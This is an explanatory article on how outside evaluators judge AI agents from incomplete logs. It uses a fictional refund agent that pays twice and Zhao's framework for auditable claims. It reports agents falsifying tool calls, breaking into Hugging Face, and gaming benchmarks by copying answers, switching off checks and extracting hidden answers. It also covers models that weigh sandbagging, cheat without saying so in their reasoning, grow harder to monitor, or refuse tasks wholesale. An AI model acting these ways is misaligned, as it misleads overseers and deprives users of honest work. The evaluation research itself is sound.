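# Can independent evaluators assess AI agents from partial records?

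## What does an outside evaluator of an AI agent get to see?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a database query or a payment system and reading the results. Companies already use agents to write software, deal with customers and draft legal documents. An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests, audits or investigates agents. Demand for external evaluators is rising. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that at the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

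An outside evaluator of an AI agent usually has only a partial record, one that leaves out some of what happened. The agent takes dozens or thousands of actions before it gives an answer, on systems that may belong to several companies, and the evaluator does not watch it work. Evaluators of chatbots mostly avoided this problem because the chatbot's answer was on the screen.

The harness is the software that runs the agent. It passes the model's tool calls to outside systems, returns the results to the model, and usually writes the record too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks, and in all of them only the harness wrote the record. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead calls the software around the model a scaffold and uses "harness" for the system that runs and grades a test.

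### A refund in ten steps

In the following fictional run, a shop has put an agent in charge of refund requests and told it to close each ticket in ten steps or fewer.

1. The agent reads a buyer's message: her kettle arrived cracked, and she wants her $80 back.
2. It looks up the order. The database returns one kettle, $80, delivered nine days ago.
3. It opens the shop's refund policy: check the buyer's identity first, pay once per order, get a manager's approval above $100.
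4. It orders a refund of $80. The payment tool refuses, because nobody has checked the buyer's identity.
5. It runs the identity check, and the buyer passes.
6. It orders the refund again. The payment tool returns a timeout error.
7. It orders the refund a third time. The tool confirms a payment of $80.
8. It emails the buyer a confirmation.
9. It marks the ticket as resolved.
10. It reports to the shop: "Refund of $80 issued, ticket closed."

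The timeout at step 6 was misleading. The payment had gone through and only the confirmation got lost, so the buyer now has $160.

A run's trajectory is everything that happened in it, recorded or not. The record is whatever a person or system wrote down about one run or many, and a transcript is the step-by-step record of a single run. Practitioners often use these terms interchangeably. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams, treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as names for the complete record of an attempt at a task. This is harmless when the record is complete, but it would cause problems in the refund run, where the first payment is part of the trajectory but doesn't appear in the transcript.

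A full record has several layers, and each leaves something open.

| Layer | In the refund run | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final result or score | "Refund of $80 issued, ticket closed" | How the agent got there, and whether the message is true |
| Tool calls | Three refund orders of $80, one identity check | Which of the orders moved money |
| Tool outputs | A refusal, a timeout, a confirmation | Whether the payment went through despite the timeout |
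| Chain of thought | Before step 7: "The last payment may have gone through. Checking costs a step. Resend." | Whether this text reflects what drove the choice |
| State of the environment before and after | The shop's payment account is $160 lower; the ticket has gone from open to resolved | Why the money moved twice |
| Settings and prompts | The refund policy, the ten-step limit, the model's version | What the agent did under them |

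The top layer is the one outsiders see most often, and it can be badly wrong. Anthropic's guide also includes an illustrative refund task. Its mechanical checks require a resolved ticket, a processed refund, and calls that verify identity, pay no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The fictional run passes all of them. Kirgis and colleagues list similar errors among the costly actions that logs have exposed, including agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A check on the payment account would have caught the error in the fictional run, which is why Anthropic separates what an agent reports at the end of a run from the outcome, the final state of the environment.

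The chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. Outsiders may get it raw, in summary or not at all. In the example, only this layer shows that the agent had considered a double payment before it resent the order. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that a model's stated reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind its actions, so evaluators need to read it with some caution.

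Settings and prompts matter because they help explain why an agent acted as it did, here because of the ten-step limit. Kirgis and colleagues note that they can be hard to reconstruct in full, since the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider each contribute part of what an agent reads. Settings alone also prove little about conduct. Zhao (2026) explains in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did.

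### Six ways to lose part of the story

A record can be partial for six reasons: nobody recorded the information, nobody kept it, the holder withheld or summarised it, the holder showed only some of the runs, the information fell outside the review's dates or scope, or somebody altered it.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, but they or their readers still faced all six gaps.

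An outside evaluator cannsee only what was recorded. If the shop's harness logs only the calls that succeed, steps 4 and 6 are missing, and the record looks like a tidy refund with one identity check and one payment. If it logs three calls to the payment tool without the amounts or replies, an auditor knows that something happened but cannot reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an action as covered but not recoverable. Default settings can produce the same result. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, a common logging standard, recommends recording the number of tokens (fragments of words) going in and out of a model but marks the messages sent to the model as "Opt-In", so a company that never opts in has no record of their text.

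Dai and colleagues found a gap of this kind in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, for this or a similar reason, and all 19 looked complete. In the Hugging Face case, the transcripts had no time stamps for individual actions, and most appeared to lack small stretches of activity.

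Records may later be deleted. If the buyer writes to the shop after two months to tell the truth, the transcript may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. The investigators of the break-in also found that records had been deleted. Agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI server before the period of the attack. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh installation, which it said erased the messages.

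The holder of a record can also keep all of it but give evaluators only part of it or a summary. A summary of the agent's reasoning at step 7 might read "retried the payment after an error", which is accurate but omits the only sentence that matters to the evaluation. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues the raw reasoning but could strike non-public information from what they published, and readers got part of the reasoning in paraphrase. The investigators therefore saw more of the record than their readers did.

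Selection is harder to notice because each transcript may be perfect. Suppose the shop's agent handled 4,000 refunds in a month and the shop sends an evaluator forty transcripts. If the shop drew them from complaints, the doubled refund is probably not among them, since few people complain about getting too much money. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 from a simpler search for transcripts in which agents had used the main message board.

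A review's dates and terms of reference also limit what an evaluator sees. A review of the shop's March refunds that stops at 31 March misses a duplicate payment that reaches the account on 2 April, and a review confined to the agent's log doesn't cover the account at all. The Hugging Face investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry.

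Alteration, unlike the rest, can put false information in the record. Dai and colleagues distinguish omissions, rewrites and fabrications. In the refund transcript, someone could delete step 6, change its "timeout" to "declined", or insert an approval that no manager gave. Zhao notes that financial auditors test separately for occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (no event is missing). An altered record can fail either test. The agent itself may also falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents falsified tool calls in over 7% of their transcripts. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none.

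### Who is looking, and with what

Academic testers mostly run the agents themselves, so they choose the harness and have transcripts of their own test runs. They can also read the logs that some public leaderboards release. Kirgis and colleagues went through hundreds of these logs. Academic testers rarely see information held by the developer, such as instructions that the provider adds to the prompt, or the runs of real customers.

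Non-profit evaluators such as METR get more access, sometimes to models that the public cannot use yet, though the developer largely sets the terms. NPR reports that SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release. Government institutes also test models before release. Ezell and colleagues cite the British and American institutes' tests of OpenAI's o1 model. Both groups have records of their own tests, but much less information about what the agent does once customers have it.

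Customers are the companies that use an agent, like the shop. The shop owns the ticket system and the payment account, so it is well placed to check the state of its own environment, but it depends on the vendor's exports for the agent's record. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes an export for two of the company's agents that combines prompts, responses, tool calls and time stamps in a single session record. The export does not cover sessions that run on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, the audit logs that a customer can download go back 180 days and contain identifiers for chats, but the customer needs a different export to get the chats' titles or text.

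Affected third parties can see whatever traces the agent left on systems they can access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on more than 17,000 recorded events, enough to reconstruct a timeline and list the credentials the intruder had touched. The company still did not know which model it was dealing with. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face was "able to recover" from logs in a sandbox the agent had used and matched with logs from its own platform. The buyer of the kettle is in a similar position. Her bank statement shows only two credits of $80 and doesn't mention an agent, but the credits reveal an error that the agent's transcript does not.

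Courts start with no records of their own, so they see only what the parties submit and what a judge orders someone to produce.

### Tests, audits and investigations

The records an outside evaluator needs also depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A capability test measures what an agent can do. For example, an evaluator might build a mock shop, send the agent two hundred made-up refund requests and count the successes. The evaluator needs the tasks, settings and scores, plus transcripts to check that the successes are genuine. If a transcript is missing, the evaluator can run the task again. The agent may behave differently the second time, but the estimate of its ability is still valid. Tests for bad behaviour, such as lying or exceeding instructions, work in much the same way.

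An audit of practices checks whether a company does what it claims to do, such as having a manager approve every refund above $100. Rerunning the agent doesn't help check this. Zhao argues that such a claim can be checked only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the shop, this could mean version 2 of the refund policy, all refunds above $100 in March, the approval log and the payment account. The check depends on coverage, the share of the relevant actions that the record contains, and hardly at all on the agent's reasoning.

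An investigation of an incident tries to explain one event, and it needs the most records. Ezell and colleagues list logs of all the agent's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of each tool, including its state before, during and after use. Nobody can rerun the original event, but investigators can test explanations of it on the same model. METR therefore wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model behind the break-in, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

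The same missing layer can therefore make one question unanswerable without affecting another. Without the chain of thought, nobody can establish whether the refund agent had considered a double payment, but the payment account still shows that it paid twice. Without the account and the bank statement, an evaluator can't tell from the transcript whether it paid twice. Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted and undecidable. An outsider with a partial record has to work out which conclusions can still be reached when particular records are missing.

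## What does an evaluator miss without the full transcript?

Companies use scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, to decide whether an agent is ready to release or worth buying. Kirgis and colleagues break that decision into three inferences: that a high score means real ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that a capable agent will also be safe to deploy. They collect cases in which one of these inferences failed and someone discovered the failure by reading the logs.

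Without the full transcript, an evaluator can miss that a score is too high or too low. Some web-browsing agents found a benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to usefulness. METR found that project maintainers would reject nearly half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software. A score also leaves out reasoning that matters for safety. OpenAI's o3 considered in its reasoning whether to do badly on a test on purpose, then answered honestly and got the same score as a model that had never considered it.

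### Twenty-five faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues' main case is τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test from the company Sierra. An AI model plays the customer. The agent talks to this customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow the airline's written policy. The usual score is pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent would complete k times out of k:

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

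Here T is the number of tasks, nᵢ the number of attempts at task i, cᵢ the number of successes, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Suppose an agent completes a task in eight of ten attempts, a success rate of 80%. There are 252 ways to pick five of those ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the agent scores 0.22 on that task for k = 5. A strict measure makes sense for customer service because an agent that follows the refund policy only four times in five is a liability.

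The researchers examined runs by 13 models. They looked first for tasks that almost every agent failed or that the more capable models failed more often than the weaker ones. They gave two AI judges the prompt, the log, the agent's submission and the expected answer, and asked whether the run deserved a pass. They then checked each question by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without the faulty tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

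Some of that rise was inevitable, because dropping tasks that nearly everyone fails will raise any average. The two averages imply a score of about 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks. The case against the benchmark therefore depends on the hand check, which looks fairly solid because a separate review by a team at Amazon reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks. Nobody could have reached that verdict from the scores alone, because an agent that misread the policy and an agent that followed it too well both get a zero.

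The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something that the policy forbids. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The ratio is rough because it comes from few tasks and an AI judge did the labelling. Still, anyone choosing an agent to handle refunds would want to know about the difference.

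### Failures that were refusals

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a different problem in its own results. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025), it reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each made ten attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks. In every task, the agent had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text, the "flag". The institute counted a task as solved if the model found the flag in at least one of its ten attempts, which is far more lenient than pass^5. On that measure, the newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the tasks.

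The team read a selection of failed transcripts. It then compared the length and composition of all 6,390, searched for key phrases, and had GPT-4.1 check the messages in a smaller sample for particular statements. One model, which the institute calls B4, had a cluster of transcripts about 800 messages long, which made up roughly 30% of its total. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered its refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

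B4's refusals were scored as failures. But a government that wants to know whether a model *can* carry out a cyberattack learns very little from a refusal, and UK AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on B4's ability at the tasks it had refused. Three other models also gave up. In between 20% and 60% of their messages on ten tasks that no model solved, they called the task impossible, asked the user for more information or told the user what to do next.

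UK AISI does not know how many more tasks B4 would have solved if it had cooperated, so the transcripts showed that one estimate was unreliable but did not provide a better one. Little of the transcript was needed to see the extent of the problem, because B4's odd cluster shows up in a plot of message counts. An outsider with only those counts would know that something was wrong with the score, but not what it was.

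### Passes without solutions

Agents can also pass a task without doing it. *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, searched the center's old transcripts for two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent gets hold of the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the work.

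In runs that had passed, CAISI found GPT-5 looking up published solutions to hacking puzzles and o4-mini switching off a failed check in a program instead of fixing the fault. Several models also passed a test by overwhelming the server, when the test required them to exploit one specific software flaw.

Successful cheating was rare in most of CAISI's logs. It accounted for at least 0.3% of runs on the hacking puzzles, about the same on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% on the software-flaw test. The SWE-bench scores alone would have misled a reader only very slightly. The bigger omission was failed attempts to cheat, which CAISI thinks are much more common. Every model it checked for this had tried to guess the flag on at least one hacking puzzle. The guesses never worked, so they did not affect the scores, but they help show how an agent behaves when it is stuck.

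SWE-bench Verified also provides the best example of what outsiders can do with published transcripts. Its tasks are old bugs in open-source software that the projects' developers have since fixed. NIST recounts how users of the benchmark discovered that agents were searching the git history, the stored record of a project's changes, and finding information from after the bug. Because the SWE-bench repository hosts the logs and trajectories of the leaderboard's entries, members of the public could assess how much this loophole had affected past results, as CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains. With scores alone, they would have had to rerun the agents or distrust the whole leaderboard.

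CAISI searched its own SWE-bench logs for the same behaviour. It found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes in some runs, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. Transcripts can therefore help rule out cheating as well as detect it. They can also show differences in how evaluators run a test. By reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted, CAISI realised that it was giving agents internet access on this benchmark while others were not.

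For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), UK AISI used an AI monitor to read the reasoning and actions of models attempting its cybersecurity tasks. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to its knowledge no successful cheating has got into them.

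### Eleven hours or 270?

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, cheating made this widely watched measurement almost meaningless for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends on how METR treats runs with cheating.

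| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6's. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years.

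Suppose Sol passes two tasks that each take a programmer eight hours. It writes the software for one and copies a hidden answer for the other. The score sheet records both as passes. An outsider who has only the sheet can calculate the figure in the bottom row but not the other two, which require knowing which passes to change or remove. Nothing in the sheet indicates that either pass needs changing.

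Transcripts show which runs involved cheating, but not which row is right. Nobody knows whether Sol could have solved those tasks honestly. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it couldn't, and counting them as successes gives cheating the same credit as an honest solution. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models on software and research tasks.

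OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's first-pass estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, but fell to about 6 after human reviewers removed successes that came from gaming the test.

### What the reasoning adds

Tool calls and their outputs are usually enough to show that an agent broke a rule. It is harder to establish whether the agent knew about the rule, but the chain of thought can help. UK AISI saw models reason about whether an action would count as cheating and then take it anyway. Without the reasoning, an evaluator could mistake the same action for a misunderstanding.

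A model's reasoning can also cast doubt on its good behaviour. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model answered almost everything correctly, but OpenAI reports that in 52% of these samples the reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in a control condition. GPT-5.5 may well behave just as honestly when it suspects nothing, but the test is weaker evidence of that than the answers alone would suggest.

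Direct comparisons also show that monitors can detect more when they have access to reasoning. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to the chain of thought improved detection of a secret side task when an agent mentioned the task in its reasoning but its tool calls contained no sign of it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors did much worse with actions alone than with the reasoning or the full set of messages. That result applies only loosely to agents, because the "actions" were final answers to questions with a planted cue. In several examples from a small model, the reasoning described the cue's influence but the final answer left it out.

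The black-box study nevertheless used only actions in its main design, since reasoning may be unavailable or may misrepresent why the agent acted. Reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is particularly weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat. UK AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which chooses how much to reason before each step, rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action. Even when asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

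*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports a more controlled test. The researchers nudged models in ways that measurably changed their behaviour, then gave an AI monitor the full reasoning and told it exactly which nudge to look for. The monitor could still miss the influence. Human reviewers who could not see the monitor's verdicts agreed with them in 88.3% of 120 sampled cases, so a poor monitor is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

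This evidence may also be becoming less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card (OpenAI's technical report on the model), as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's own misbehaviour. The card says the decrease appears in OpenAI's standard tests, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes it as calling the decrease "substantial". OpenAI stresses that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to do so. It also says that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in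 a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks.

That last number is hard for an outsider to interpret. The flags could have halved because the model behaved better or because its reasoning revealed less. METR had raised the second possibility in June, before Astra's release. It said it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to evade detection. It added that a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, and that doing so would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

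### Is it worth reading them all?

Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections to reading transcripts. One is that evaluators should build better benchmarks instead. They reply that no designer can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. The τ-Bench case slightly weakens this reply, because contradictory answer keys are ordinary mistakes that a careful designer could have avoided. But people had been using the benchmark with those mistakes in it, and the researchers found them by reading logs. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and states the rules more clearly, but it still reviews transcripts.

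How an agent passes a benchmark matters because the benchmark has to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. An agent that passes a bug-fixing task by finding the later fix in the project's history has shown some resourcefulness but almost nothing about its ability to repair software, since a programmer with a new bug has no such fix to look up. The objection that a pass should count however the agent got it would be reasonable if passing the test were all the agent had to do.

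Having an AI model check the transcripts would be a modest expense for a government institute, which weakens the objection about cost. UK AISI paid about £30 to have a model check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement. At that rate, the same check on all 6,390 transcripts would cost around £2,100, and probably less, since successful runs tended to be shorter.

The reliability of AI judges is a more serious worry, because at this scale they do most of the reading. On τ-Bench, the GPT-5 judge flagged 35 of the 50 tasks as faulty, and the hand check confirmed 23 of them, so about a third of its flags were wrong. It missed only two faulty tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did a little better, with 24 correct flags out of 33. Judges like these are useful for deciding what a person should read, and CAISI deliberately started with judges that flag too much for that reason, but their raw counts would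 be unreliable as published findings.

Simple rules are cheaper than AI judges and seem more objective, but they have problems too. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested eight models on school arithmetic problems, using a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. The researchers could compare automatic labels with what had happened because they knew what the calculator should have returned, what it did return and what the model used next. They also replayed the tool calls to confirm that the traces were accurate.

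One rule labelled a run as "verified" if the model entered the same calculation again. In one run the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 carried on with 6, without a second call or any comment. The rule worked as written and recorded no verification, but anyone reading the label would think the model had accepted the calculator's answer without checking it. Models quietly corrected between 10% and 85% of the faults the researchers could classify in this way, depending on the model.

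The rule also made the opposite mistake of giving credit for checking that had not taken place. It disagreed with a human reviewer in 14 of 81 cases, and 12 of those were errors of this kind, for instance when a model was stuck in a loop and kept repeating itself. In the fictional run, the refund agent's third refund order is identical to its second, so a rule like this would label the call that caused the double payment as a verification.

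Agreement was 83% (67 of 81 cases), but a rule that always answered "no" would have reached 93%, because the reviewer found no verification in 75 of the cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people who labelled a random sample without seeing the automatic labels also had a kappa of 0.29 with each other. Part of the problem is evidently the question, since two careful readers of the same transcript can disagree about whether the agent verified its result.

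Adeniji and colleagues then tried a chemistry task, in which models had to look up values they couldn't work out themselves. In arithmetic, three of the models had re-entered between 41% and 70% of the faulty calculations. None of them did so in chemistry, and when a lookup returned a wrong value, the models used it in 681 of 702 cases. An evaluator who relied on a "verification rate" from the arithmetic test would have been badly misled about the harder chemistry task.

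The chemistry task also produced a counterpart to B4's refusals. One model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 52% on a version without planted faults, but in many of its failed runs the server had failed to process a lookup the model requested. On the runs that the server handled properly, the model scored 97%. The researchers recommend publishing each automatic label with the evidence behind it, and stating whether the label's question applied to the run and whether something cut the run short.

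## Which claims can a partial record prove or refute?

Suppose the kettle shop claims that its agent never refunds an order twice. The buyer's bank statement, which shows two credits of $80, is enough to refute this. Proving the claim would be much harder, because even if the shop handed over 4,000 transcripts that each show a single refund, the agent could have issued a second refund that nobody recorded.

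Zhao uses this asymmetry as the basis of a method for checking claims about agents. The method borrows from financial auditing, where, before accepting a job, accountants confirm that they have suitable criteria and can obtain the evidence.

### What makes a claim checkable

Zhao calls a claim auditable if the auditor can obtain the records and if the claim specifies, before anyone reaches a verdict, its policy, the actions and period it covers, the records to be used and who writes them, and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. A claim that an agent never does something also has to be limited to a period, such as March, because no record covers the future. The claim has to identify who writes the records because they can usually leave things out.

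Zhao gives a rule with three verdicts for claims that every action in a group complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an authenticated action in the group broke the policy. If the breach is an omission, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the missing item must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in the group, and each action complied. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

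*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) uses a similar rule to diagnose faults in groups of agents. It considers every complete run that could have produced the available records. The records establish a fault if it occurs in all of those runs and rule it out if it occurs in none. If it occurs in only some, the verdict is unknown. Removing records can only add possible runs, so it may change a verdict to unknown but should never reverse it. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from a missing payment log that there was no double payment.

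A single missing field can also make a record inconclusive. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the record whether an agent complied, however many entries there are. Zhao finds such a gap in AIMS, a draft internet standard for managing agents' identities. Its minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields couldn't show whether a person had approved an email to a particular address.

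### One month of emails

Zhao uses an invented teaching example in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as the auditable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7.

P-7 requires a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it doesn't cover emails without attachments and allows approval in batches.

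The relevant logs are the agent's own, the authorization server's record of grants, and the mail gateway's record of deliveries. Every external email has to pass through the gateway, which also computes a hash of each attachment, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. Zhao considers five states of the evidence.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. The auditor can't decide the March claim from this because a configuration doesn't record what the agent sent. To decide the claim, the auditor would need the delivery and grant logs.

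State B concerns an email labelled tx-19. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded a delivery to the same recipient, with the same hash, at 10:02:15. This email complied with P-7, but the claim about March lacks support until the auditor has matched every other delivery to an approval.

State C is the exception, because its records contradict the March claim. The gateway delivered email tx-23 to an outside address. The agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window but no grant. The server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. If the server's log had a gap in that period, the grant might have been in the gap, and the verdict would be undecidable.

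The user may well have wanted to send tx-23, and the verdict doesn't imply otherwise. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which builds on Zhao's argument, argues that the record of a decision should state what it does not establish. Such a statement would be useful here, because a reader could easily take "contradicted" to mean that the agent went behind the user's back.

In State D, the agent's log also names no grant for email tx-31, and it lacks the identifier that would link the email to entries in other logs. But the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The lost log may have recorded a grant, so reporting a violation would be an error. The verdict for this email is undecidable, and the lost log is the record most likely to change it. Zhao treats the loss as a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

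In State E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained (each entry includes a hash of the one before), and all the checks succeed. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it did not log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, so if the agent sent it and the grant log is complete, it broke P-7. If a person sent it, the claim does not cover it. The verdict for this email is undecidable until another record identifies the sender, such as a gateway record of which program sent each message.

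The record contradicts the March claim, whatever the auditor later learns about tx-31 and the fourth email. Even without tx-23, finding the missing records for tx-31 and the email would not be enough to support the claim.

### Why one exception is enough

Zhao derives these verdicts from a simple model. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It can leave actions out, but it never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their logs. A "world" is one possible history of the month, including its records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

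The main result is the same-records lemma. Let R(w) be the records that the rule reads in world w:

If R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, a sound rule returns "undecidable" in both.

The proof is that the rule receives the same records in both worlds, so it must return the same verdict, but "supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁. The same argument applies to the refund run. The payment that timed out had failed in one world and gone through in another. The agent's transcript is identical in both, so it cannot show whether the agent paid once or twice.

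Zhao's proposition explains why one exception can refute a claim. Suppose a policy requires a grant for every action, the records show an action *a* that the claim covers, and a complete grant log contains no grant for *a*. In every world that fits these records, *a* happened, because the model excludes invented actions, and *a* had no grant, because a complete log would show one. The claim is therefore false in every such world.

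A partial record can refute a claim more easily than it can prove one, and the difference is larger for simple prohibitions. One authenticated March email to a journalist refutes "the agent did not email journalists in March" without any other logs. Refuting "the agent sent nothing without approval" takes the email plus evidence that no approval existed, which requires a complete log of approvals granted.

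Three corollaries describe when support is impossible. The coverage corollary applies when a violating action could be added to any possible world without changing the independent records. No sound rule can then return "supported". If the claim is true in some world, adding a violation that the agent leaves out of its log produces a world with the same records where the claim is false, so the lemma applies. For this reason, the shop's 4,000 clean transcripts cannot support the claim if the agent's own harness is their only source.

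The corollary on authorization applies the same reasoning to approvals. If the only evidence of an approval is in the agent's own log, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved the action. The same problem arises if an independent log records an approval but omits a detail that the policy requires, such as the recipient.

The corollary on integrity and completeness applies to logs that companies advertise as tamper-proof. Signatures and hash chains help establish integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since they were written, but they cannot establish completeness, meaning that every action was logged, because the signatures remain valid even if an action was never logged. Depositing a checkpoint of the log with an outside party makes it harder to rewrite the log later, but the checkpoint covers only the entries that the audited party chose to submit.

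### When the log may contain inventions

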